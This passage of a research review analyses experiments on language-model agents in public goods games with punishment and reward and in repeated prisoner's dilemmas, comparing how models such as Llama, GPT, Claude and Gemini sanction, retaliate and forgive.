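Here d is the other agent's lead in payoff. An agent with the same payoff has a 50% chance of being copied, and one that is three points ahead has a 95% chance.

The researchers started from two different mixes of strategies and ran each under three punishment rules, for ten meals per run. When they let the model decide how many points punishment cost and how many it took away, reluctant cooperators came to dominate both populations. When punishing cost one point and took away three or six, reluctant cooperators died out, and moralists and cooperator-punishers took over.

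The prompts and the formula produced most of this result. The model followed its assigned strategy without error, and the formula determined which strategies spread. The experiment shows that Llama 3 can carry out a punishment policy and that a selfish strategy stops being profitable when the fines are well targeted and large enough, but not that the model would choose to punish free riders on its own. Each condition also had only one run. Once nobody was defecting, moralists and cooperator-punishers earned the same and copied each other at random, so chance could decide which prevailed.

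The theory behind the simulation comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. As the title says, punishment can also support behavior other than cooperation. If Llama had been instructed to punish whoever ordered the budget meal, the same process could have made expensive meals the norm.

### Larger and commercial models

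Teo and Bin Tareaf tested no model with more than 32 billion parameters. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four larger open models play ten rounds together in mixed groups: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mixtral 8x22B and DeepSeek-V3. The prompt explained the fines before every contribution and told each model to maximise its own score. In one set of games, players contributed 48% of their endowment and earned 184 tokens each. When they could first send the group a single word, contributions rose to 71% but earnings fell to 128 tokens.

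Players who contributed nothing and fined nobody would have earned 200 tokens. Under the game's rules, players should have earned about 258 tokens before fines without messages, when they contributed 48%, and about 285 with messages, when they contributed 71%. Punishment apparently destroyed 73 tokens per player without messages and 158 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that players who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

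These earnings call for some caution because another figure in the same study does not fit the game's rules. When the pot multiplied contributions by four and everyone contributed everything, players should have earned 800 tokens over ten rounds, but Madmoun and Lahlou report 480. Their public goods game without punishment also lasted only three rounds instead of ten, so the study has no matching comparison for judging whether fines raised or lowered contributions. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 fined the lowest contributor, though that player had given 10 tokens and the others only slightly more, between 12 and 15.

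Evidence on commercial models comes mostly from other games. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o played a donor game, in which one player gives up resources so that another gains more. The half of each generation with the most resources survived, and new agents could learn from the survivors' strategies. Costly punishment affected cooperation differently in each model. The review *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reports that punishment helped one model's population sustain cooperation. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested commercial models in a public goods game with sanctions, but let players choose whether to join the group that could impose them.

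*Guardrails Between Agents* also describes a simulated marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions. Such a guarantee does not depend on agents punishing the right player.

None of these studies ran a current commercial model in the standard public goods game with and without fines and recorded whom it punished. The models that Teo and Bin Tareaf tested are far weaker than models now in wide use, and the change at 32B in whom the models punished gives some reason to think that stronger models would fine free riders more consistently. This might still not raise contributions, especially if stronger models also infer that a fine in the last round cannot change what anyone contributes.

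The result may also depend on the kind of public good. Teo, Bin Tareaf, and Madmoun and Lahlou all used the standard game, in which each token adds the same amount to the pot. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, compared it with a version in which the smallest contribution determines what the group receives. Their participants came from southern Europe, where antisocial punishment is common, and this punishment damaged cooperation in the standard game. In the smallest-contribution version, participants punished less, and the option to punish raised contributions substantially.

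## Whether models choose punishment or reward

In most of the experiments so far, players could punish but not reward each other. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let players pay to do either, all nine model versions they tested favoured rewards, unlike people. The models may be averse to punishing, but they might have preferred rewards even without such an aversion, because many of the groups contained no free riders and punishing cost the group far more than rewarding did.

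### A choice between two groups

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted a 2006 experiment in which Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let people choose whether to play under sanctions. Seven agents, all copies of one model, played a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined either a sanctioning group or a sanction-free group. Each agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among that group's members. After seeing the contributions, members of the sanctioning group could punish or reward one another.

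Each agent also received another 20 tokens. Members of the sanctioning group could spend these on rewards or punishments and kept the rest. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one, while a punishment cost one token and took three from the target. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

Agents could not send messages. They saw the last five rounds of play, but the program renumbered the players every round, so an agent could not knowingly return a favour or take revenge on a particular player.

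In the table, an agent counts as free riding in a round if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last column is an estimate based on the average earnings, as explained below.

| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riding | Time in sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Punishment tokens per member per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 93% by the end | 1.66 | not available |
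| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 0.50 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 0.88 | 3.8 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 0.08 | 1.1 |
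| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 0.60 | 3.0 |

All four non-reasoning models contributed more than any reasoning model, which is the study's main finding. But o3-mini, which has three rows for its different reasoning settings, contributed more as its reasoning effort rose. This is weak evidence because the high setting had only one run, while the other rows are averages of five, but it does not suggest that more reasoning always makes a model less cooperative.

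### How much the models punished

The ratio of punishments to rewards does not show how much a model punished. A group that hands out hundreds of rewards can have a very low ratio and still punish regularly. The earnings give a rough idea of the amount, because a reward only moves a token from one agent to another, while each punishment token destroys four. Contributions add 0.6 tokens each, so across all seven agents

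average earnings = 40 + 0.6 × average contribution − 4 × punishment tokens per agent

The high-effort o3-mini agents contributed an average of 12.6 tokens, so they should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without punishment. They earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. The shortfall of 10.6 tokens corresponds to about 2.6 punishment tokens per agent, or 3.8 for each agent in the sanctioning group.

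The estimate assumes that every sanction reached a valid target. A reward without a valid target would also have lowered earnings, so the estimates for models that gave many rewards, such as Llama, may be too high. The estimates for GPT-4o mini, o1-mini and high-effort o3-mini, which punished a lot, are more reliable.

One o1-mini agent joined the sanctioning group in the first round and contributed 10 tokens. The others punished it, and it reported a payoff of about −10.7. It then moved to the other group, contributed nothing, and later cited this loss as a reason to stay away. People in the 2006 experiment had moved towards the sanctioning group. An agent that can switch groups may respond to punishment by leaving, which players in the standard public goods game cannot do.

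### Aversion or a sensible reading of the payoffs

If everyone contributes, punishment has no purpose and wastes four tokens each time. Rewards waste nothing, since agents who give each other equal rewards end up where they started. An agent that cares about the group's total would therefore avoid punishing in such a group, even if it would readily punish a free rider.

Punishment becomes more effective than reward once somebody free rides. In a group of seven, each contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens to the contributor, so a player who contributes all 20 loses 15.4 tokens. The other six would have to promise 16 reward tokens to offset that loss, but they could make free riding unprofitable by spending one punishment token each.

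This situation never arose for the four non-reasoning models, because none of their agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer. In one explanation, Llama proposed to reward full contributors and "potentially punish those who have not, if there were any". The human ratio covers the whole experiment, including early rounds when people were still free riding. A fairer comparison would count punishments per free rider that a player could have punished.

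Even in the reasoning models' games, many free riders probably could not be fined. o1-preview's agents free rode about half the time and rarely punished, but according to its explanations, agents in the sanctioning group contributed fully and those in the other group contributed nothing. Agents in the sanctioning group could not fine agents in the other group.

Some of the evidence suggests leniency. GPT-4o contributed at least 15 tokens only 53% of the time, so the groups contained plenty of middling contributors, whom people often punish too, but it recorded essentially no punishments. Yet the same model punished almost every time in Li and Shirado's third-party game, where the offence was serious and rewarding was not an option. This looks more like a preference for rewarding when both options are available than a refusal to punish.

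The models' stated reasons are harder to interpret. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to categorize the reasons models gave for their sanctioning decisions. For the models that became more cooperative over time, 85% of these reasons mentioned encouraging cooperation, 35% mentioned moral considerations, and about 31% mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. An agent that holds back because it fears retaliation is protecting its earnings and may not object to punishment itself.

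Recognizing the game also does not readily explain why the models preferred rewards. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that the prompt named the public goods game, which a model would probably recognize from its training data. But the best-known experiments with this game are about punishment, so a model that repeated their results should have punished more.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did one extra run each with Llama and o1-mini that could have helped test the payoff explanation. In these runs, a punishment removed one token from its target instead of three, so it destroyed two tokens in total rather than four. If this waste discouraged punishment, the models should have punished more. The published results for these runs give contributions, group choices and free riding, but not the number of punishments or rewards, so they don't show whether this happened.

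Separating the two explanations would require a game in which punishment and reward cost the group the same. For example, the three tokens taken from a punished player could go to the other members, and a reward of three tokens could come from the other members in equal shares. Either way, the group would lose only the one token that the sanctioning player paid. A model that had been responding to waste would then stop preferring rewards, while a model averse to punishing would still prefer them. Every model should also face the same programmed free rider, sometimes with punishment as the only tool. If a model did not punish that free rider even when punishing was free and wasted nothing, it would be reasonable to conclude that the model was averse to punishing.

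### Rules that agents write for themselves

An agent might also be willing to punish but unwilling to make punishment a rule. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared two ways of writing rules for groups of six agents, all running on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. In the first, called deliberation, the agents started with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes, and the group decided by majority vote, with no discussion beforehand.

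In the second, a program ran a 30-iteration evolutionary search for good rules before the game began. A language model wrote variations on existing rules, the program scored each set in a simulation, and high-scoring sets became the starting point for more variations. The agents then had to play under the resulting rules and could not change them.

The agents played in three environments. In a grid world, they gathered materials for building projects and could attack or steal. In a trading game, they exchanged goods to meet private goals. The third was a public goods game in which each player received 10 tokens a round and could pay one token to remove three from someone else. In all three, the program eliminated the worst-performing agent every ten turns. The researchers scored each run by

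score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Because of the eliminations, the highest possible score was about 0.6. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Environment | No rules | Rules agents voted for | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pot multiplied by 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, pot multiplied by 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
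| Public goods, pot multiplied by 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The best evolved rules for the public goods game required players to contribute all 10 tokens, announce that they would do so, and spend one token punishing someone who had contributed less. With six players and a pot multiplied by 1.5, a player gains 7.5 tokens by contributing nothing but loses three to each punisher, so three punishers make free riding unprofitable. The search had optimized the rules for this multiplier. When it fell to 0.75, contributing reduced the group's total, but the rules still required it and became the worst of the three options.

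By contrast, Niranjani and colleagues report that agents did not propose costly peer punishment in any of the 30 deliberation runs. Their definition requires the punishing agent to bear the cost, so it excludes the penalties that agents adopted in 29 of the runs. A typical rule in the public goods game would automatically deduct tokens from anyone who contributed too little. The program did not carry out these deductions, so the rules had no force unless the agents chose to follow them.

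The penalties suggest that these agents were willing to write sanctions but assumed that some authority would apply them at no cost to any player. Niranjani and colleagues instead conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members.

The count of zero in 30 also makes the contrast look stronger than it was. Only the ten public goods runs had a dedicated option to pay to punish, although attacks in the grid world could have served a similar purpose. The instructions for the evolutionary search listed this option and its price, and the instructions for the model that evaluated the rules included a question about whether the rules used punishment strategically. The printed instructions for proposing rules by deliberation mentioned neither the option nor its strategic use. The published breakdown covers only rules that groups adopted, so it would not show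 a punishment rule that an agent proposed and the others voted down.

The agents apparently punished one another while playing. Niranjani and colleagues list no spending on punishment in any public goods run, but the results do not fit this. With a multiplier of 1, contributing neither creates nor destroys tokens, so total wealth should have been the same under any rules, but groups without rules ended with about 13% less than groups under the evolved rules. Punishment would explain the gap if the groups without rules spent about 58 tokens on it per run, and their scores are also lower by roughly the amount this spending would subtract. The same calculation gives about 11 tokens for groups that voted on their own rules, so deliberation may have helped partly by reducing punishment.

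It is also unclear whether the punishment rule made the evolved rules successful. Players under those rules contributed nearly everything and hardly ever punished. They may have contributed because of the threat of punishment, or because the rules told them to contribute 10 tokens. Running the same rules without the punishment clause would show whether the threat mattered.

If models prefer measures other than punishment when writing rules, they resemble people in this respect. When groups of people vote on whether to allow rewards or punishments, they typically choose rewards, even though punishment sustains more cooperation.

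### Sanctions that fail at the vote

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents proposed very harsh measures but seldom passed them. Groups of five agents shared a fishery and wrote laws as short computer programs. A law could fine an agent for catching too much or remove it from the group. A group might expel a blameless member because there was too little fish for everyone, so removal was not necessarily punishment.

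Before each vote, agents saw a preview of what the law would do. Laws whose preview named someone to be removed made up 17% of the 2,171 proposals in the main experiment, but only 1.6% of these laws passed. In a controlled test, Rehm gave voters different versions of one removal law. Voters approved the law 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later round and the preview showed no effects. Two thirds of the written reasons for votes on the second version mentioned the removal, so many voters understood what it would do.

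Telling voters that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a warning also reduced support for removing another agent, by 28 percentage points. The law they were voting on met none of these conditions. Telling them that the removed agent would not survive reduced support by only 10 points. These agents objected more to improper procedure than to the harm. A general aversion to hurting others would not produce this pattern.

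### One agent with the power to punish

In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave a single manager the power to sanction. Five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a pot multiplied by 1.6. The manager saw each agent's contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens on punishments and 10 on rewards. Each token spent took three from an agent or gave it three. Under the payoff formula, the manager paid for this out of its own earnings, so punishment was costly. Each token spent on rewards raised the group's total by two, while each token spent on punishments lowered it by four. These prices favour rewards even more than those in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study.

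The six models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok's cooperation rate rose from 16% without a manager to 100% when a manager could punish it. An agent counted as cooperating if it contributed any amount. Only the groups with a manager could exchange messages, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the manager from the effect of communication.

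Messages alone account for most of the rise in cooperation. When Grok agents could talk but had no manager, 95% of their decisions were cooperative, and they contributed 19 of their 20 tokens on average. Qwen Plus's cooperation rate rose from 0% to 62% with messages alone. With both messages and a manager, it was 56 to 76%, depending on how the group chose the manager. Rates varied widely between runs of the same game without messages. DeepSeek V3 cooperated 64% of the time in one experiment and 97% in another, so a difference of a few points between conditions means little.

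Mixed groups provide better evidence that a manager helps, because their members could exchange messages whether or not they had one. Each group combined five of the six models. With an elected manager, cooperation was 99 to 100% in every mix. Without one, it was 99.5% in the mix that left out Qwen and between 80.5% and 90% in the other five. Where Qwen and Grok played together without a manager, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the final round. However, each mix without a manager had only two trials.

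Seyedin and colleagues report little about which managers punished. They describe Grok as a silent manager that enforced cooperation through punishment. Claude was the only model to warn of punishment in private messages, which it did 13 times, always while campaigning to become manager. But the only published tally covers six pairings in which a manager from one model family supervised four workers from another, and it lists no punishments or rewards in any of them. Cooperation in these groups was still between 91% and 100%.

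If that tally is right, either the managers never needed to use their power or talking was enough. But the tally may be missing some punishments or rewards. Without sanctions, a group that contributed more should have earned more. Yet the group of Claude workers under a Qwen manager earned slightly more than the group of Qwen workers under GPT-4o, even though contributions averaged 10 tokens in the first group and 13.4 in the second.

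Seyedin and colleagues also wrote prompts for a manager who could only punish. None of their twelve experiments compared that manager with one who could only reward, so the results cannot show whether workers responded to the threat of a fine or the prospect of a bonus.

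## Retaliation and forgiveness in repeated games

Players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cannot pay to fine or reward each other. A player whose partner defects can only defect in return, or cooperate and hope the partner does too. Many recent models cooperate until a partner defects and then usually stop at once. They differ in what makes them cooperate again and in whether they cooperate in the last round, after which nobody can retaliate.

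### Three strategies and what they deter

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, so it retaliates once for each defection and cooperates again after the partner does. Grim trigger also starts by cooperating, but after a single defection it defects for the rest of the game. Generous tit-for-tat follows tit-for-tat but ignores some defections, for example one in ten. This helps when players make mistakes, because one accidental defection causes two tit-for-tat players to take turns defecting, and ignoring a defection ends the cycle.

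Retaliation deters a selfish partner only if the game is likely to go on. Take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, and let δ be the chance that another round follows. A player who always cooperates with grim trigger earns 3 points a round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total on average. A player who defects earns 5 points once and then 1 point in every later round. Cooperation pays at least as well when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

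Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Grim trigger can therefore sustain cooperation if the game has at least an even chance of continuing after each round.

Forgiving defections makes retaliation a weaker deterrent. A player facing tit-for-tat can defect once for 5 points, then cooperate and accept 0 points in the next round to restore cooperation. Steady cooperation would have earned 3 points in each of those rounds, so tit-for-tat deters this only if δ is at least two thirds. If generous tit-for-tat forgives one defection in ten, δ must be at least 0.74. Even in a game that never ends, generous tit-for-tat stops deterring a selfish partner once it forgives more than a third of defections.

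Besides forgiveness, researchers usually measure reciprocation, or how often a player cooperates after the partner cooperated. Tit-for-tat scores 100% for reciprocation and 0% for forgiveness. Grim trigger also scores 0% for forgiveness, so that measure does not distinguish them. The two strategies differ only when a partner defects and later cooperates, after which tit-for-tat resumes cooperating and grim trigger keeps defecting.

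### GPT-4's grudge and other early findings

In one of the first such experiments, *Playing repeated games with large language models* (posted in 2023, published in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine, much like a grim trigger strategy. Changing the order of the options, their labels, the cover story or the length of the game did not make it reliably more forgiving.

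GPT-4 scored more by continuing to defect than it would have by forgiving the program. In this version of the game, a player earned 10 points for defecting on a cooperator and 8 for mutual cooperation. GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting in the last nine rounds, and it would have earned 72 by cooperating. The program never retaliated, so forgiving it would have benefited only the program.

GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds against a program that always cooperated, earning 80 points when it could have earned 100 by defecting. It defected against a cooperating partner only if that partner had defected earlier.

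Akata and colleagues then told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in every round, including the first, which looks more like exploitation than revenge. When they told it instead that the other player could make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after the defection. People also forgive more readily when experimenters tell them that a defection may have been an accident.

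Other models of the period were more lenient. Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds against programs that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. They called a player nice if it did not defect first, retaliatory if it answered an unprovoked defection with a defection, and forgiving if it tended to cooperate again. Tit-for-tat has all three traits, but no model showed all three against any single opponent. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave readily when the partner defected less than 30% of the time, but they seldom retaliated. Llama 3 rarely forgave, and it cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the partner never defected.

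A random partner does not react to retaliation or forgiveness, so a player earns the most against it by defecting every time. Llama 3's harsher play was closer to this strategy. Some of the apparent forgiveness may also have been confusion. When Llama 2 played against a program that always defected, and its prompt showed the full history, it learned to defect within about ten rounds but drifted back to full cooperation after round 50. When the prompt showed only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting.

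In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used 240 classic strategies as opponents, many of which react to the other player's moves. They describe their models as nice, quick to retaliate and generous, much like the best of those strategies. They do not name the models, so readers can learn little from the result about how any particular model has changed.

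### When the game may end at any moment

If retaliation is meant to protect future cooperation, it should depend on how many rounds are likely to remain. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which each match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after every round. The players were two copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ten classic strategies. After each of five phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and the others lost them. The prompt included the payoffs, the chance of ending, the history of the match and an instruction to maximize the model's total score.

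When the game has a 10% or 25% chance of ending, it continues often enough for all three strategies described above to deter a selfish partner, but at 75% none of them can. Gemini's cooperation rate followed this pattern, falling from 85% at a 10% chance to 77% at 25% and 2% at 75%. GPT-4o mini's rates were 88%, 87% and 96%. In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini had none left by the third phase.

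The table shows how often each model cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round. The last three rows come from a separate tournament in which three language models played one another, a random player and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. Each match in that tournament had a 10% chance of ending after every round.

| Model and chance of ending | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
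|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 10% | 99% | 16% | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-4o mini, 25% | 100% | 19% | 56% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini, 75% | 100% | 17% | did not occur | did not occur |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10% | 99% | 3% | 20% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 25% | 98% | 2% | 13% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, mostly AI opponents | 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly AI opponents | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |
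| Claude 3 Haiku, mostly AI opponents | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |

In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini retaliated five times out of six in the few matches that continued after a partner had exploited it, so Payne and Alloui-Cros's description of its play as unconditional cooperation is not quite right. Its score suffered because it opened with cooperation when most matches would end before it could respond.

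Claude 3 Haiku forgave so much that a partner could have gained slightly by always defecting. At the rates in the table, it would have cooperated with such a partner in about half of all rounds, and the partner would have averaged 3.06 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. The same calculation gives a constant defector only 1.9 points a round against GPT-4o mini.

GPT-4o mini forgave 16% of exploitations in the ordinary tournament and 47% in the tournament among AI opponents, although the chance of a match ending was the same in both. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret similar shifts in Gemini's play as adaptation to its surroundings. But the models had no memory of earlier matches and the prompt did not describe the other players, so a model could react only to the moves in the current match. The forgiveness rates therefore depend partly on how the opponents played, and a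 rate from one tournament cannot be assumed to hold in another.

The models also had to write a reason before each move, and two other language models classified a tenth of the nearly 32,000 reasons. In the 75% tournament, Gemini mentioned the likely end of the game in 146 of 148 classified reasons, and GPT-4o mini did so in 3 of 10. In one of those three, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the game would end but cooperated to build trust in case it continued. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the reasoning shapes the decisions. Gemini's drop to 2% cooperation is better evidence for this than the written reasons, because it shows that the stated chance of the game ending changed the model's moves.

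Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, avoided the problem of differing opponents by using no opponent in most of their experiments. They described the outcome of the previous round and asked each model for its next move, repeating every question 50 times. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the same answers whether the chance of the game ending was 1% or 50%. As that chance rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less in the first round and after mutual cooperation, while GPT-5 cooperated less after it had exploited its partner and after mutual defection.

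Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points and cooperating with a defector earned 0, while mutual defection earned x and defecting on a cooperator earned 10 + x. The grim-trigger condition then becomes δ ≥ x/10, so each one-point increase in x raises the required chance of another round by ten percentage points. GPT-5 moved towards constant defection as x approached 10. Claude Sonnet 4 kept the same strategy for every value below 10, so its response to a partner's last move apparently did not depend on whether responding was worthwhile.

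### Twenty-five models over ten rounds

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, by Felipe Affonso, is a much larger comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included this number. Sixteen mostly smaller models played one another, themselves and scripted opponents, with five trials per combination. Nine larger models played only scripted opponents, with one trial per combination. The scripts for the prisoner's dilemma included tit-for-tat, grim trigger, constant cooperation, constant defection and random play. The newest models tested were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their developers have since released newer ones.

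Affonso calculated reciprocation and forgiveness across ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The table shows some of the results, along with how often each model cooperated in the last two rounds.

| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
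| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

All 25 models cooperated after fewer than a quarter of defections. The most forgiving, Mistral's small model Ministral 14B, cooperated after 24.1% of them.

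Affonso sorts the models into four main types:

- Strict reciprocators, such as Claude Opus 4.6, cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection.
- Grudge-holders, such as the Gemini 3 models, also cooperate more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection.
- Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, rarely cooperate whatever the partner does.
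- The one anti-reciprocator, Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated after 14.3% of cooperative moves and 22.2% of defections.

Two further types cover models with weaker versions of reciprocity.

The difference between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is small. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181, a difference of three decisions. GPT-4.1 meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator. The contrast is clearer among models with more data. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated after about 6 of 1,875 defections, and Claude Haiku 4.5 after about 121 of 2,370.

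Affonso likens the grudge-holders to grim trigger and the strict reciprocators to tit-for-tat, but both strategies would score zero for forgiveness. The last round explains part of Gemini 3 Pro's lower rate of cooperation after cooperation, so that rate is not clear evidence of lasting grudges. The model always defected in round 10, one of the nine rounds that follow another, so it could not have scored much above 89% even if it never held a grudge. A direct test for grudges would use only rounds in which a partner had defected earlier and then cooperated.

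Llama's odd pattern also needs confirmation. The same model reciprocated normally in Pal and colleagues' experiment, cooperating in all 50 trials after mutual cooperation and in 13 of 50 after a partner had exploited it. In Affonso's experiment, it may have mixed up the letters that stood for each move. According to the supplementary notes, the letter for cooperation changed from one round to the next, which a weaker model could easily lose track of. The ten games also include one about visiting a bar that is pleasant only when it is not crowded, and cooperating after a defection in that game does not really show forgiveness.

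### The last round

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 56.9% of final rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none, and GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round. According to Affonso, people cooperate in about 10 to 20% of final rounds when they know the length of the game.

Against tit-for-tat, ten rounds of cooperation earn 30 points. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern of nine rounds of cooperation followed by a defection earns the most, at 32, and GPT-5 Nano's constant defection earns by far the least, at 14. Textbook theory nevertheless recommends constant defection between two selfish players who both reason backwards from the end. Gemini's play fits the better-known idea that a selfish player may cooperate to keep a partner cooperating and defect once the partner can no longer respond.

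Affonso suggests that Claude's cooperation in the last round reflects cooperation as an end in itself, but allows that the model may not reason backwards from the end of the game. The averages also fit a simpler explanation, that Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rule in every round and ignored the end of the game. It cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9, and its usual response rates would produce 57% cooperation if about 59% of its opponents had cooperated in the previous round. The comparison with people is also uneven, because some of Claude's scripted opponents always cooperated.

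Other models have also played the last round like any other. Pal and colleagues had five models play one another for exactly ten rounds and told them so. GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game and in no other round. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 cooperated throughout, although defecting in the last round earns more whatever the partner does. Since these four models come from four developers, their cooperation can be explained without assuming that one developer has a special commitment to it.

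### Retaliation, self-protection or imitation

A player that defects after a partner's defection may be punishing the partner. It may instead expect the partner to defect again and prefer 1 point to 0. Or it may only be repeating the partner's last move, which is an easy pattern for a language model to continue. The score on the forgiveness measure is equally low in all three cases.

Pal and colleagues' questions give the best evidence against pure imitation. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated after each outcome, with tit-for-tat for comparison.

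| Player | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | about 50 | 0 | 27 | about 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

None of the five models simply copied its partner's last move. A model that did would defect whenever its partner had just defected, regardless of its own last move. Claude Sonnet 4 always defected if it had cooperated and its partner had defected, but always cooperated if both had defected. GPT-4o kept defecting after it had defected and its partner had cooperated.

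Self-protection does not explain Claude's answers well either. A partner who has just defected may do so again whether or not Claude defected too, but Claude defected only when it had earned less than the partner in the previous round, which looks like an attempt to get even. When the prompt described two earlier rounds, Claude also defected after mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the round before that. Neither copying the partner's last move nor avoiding an immediate threat would produce this delayed response.

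Claude's strategy is easy to exploit. Against a partner who always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the partner earns 5 points, then 1, then 5 again. The average of 3 equals the reward for mutual cooperation, but because the 5 comes first, when the game might end after any round the partner does slightly better by defecting than by cooperating. Claude still won 12 of 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues calculated from the models' answers, because the other four models rarely exploited this strategy.

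The results don't rule out retrieval, because researchers have studied Claude's strategy, which they call Forgiver, and GPT-4o's answers exactly match grim trigger. The histories were also invented, so a model had to respond to moves it might never have made. In Akata and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 became more forgiving when it learned that the other player could make mistakes, which again counts against copying. But a player who thinks a defection was an accident has less reason to take revenge or to fear another defection, so that result doesn't distinguish retaliation from self-protection.

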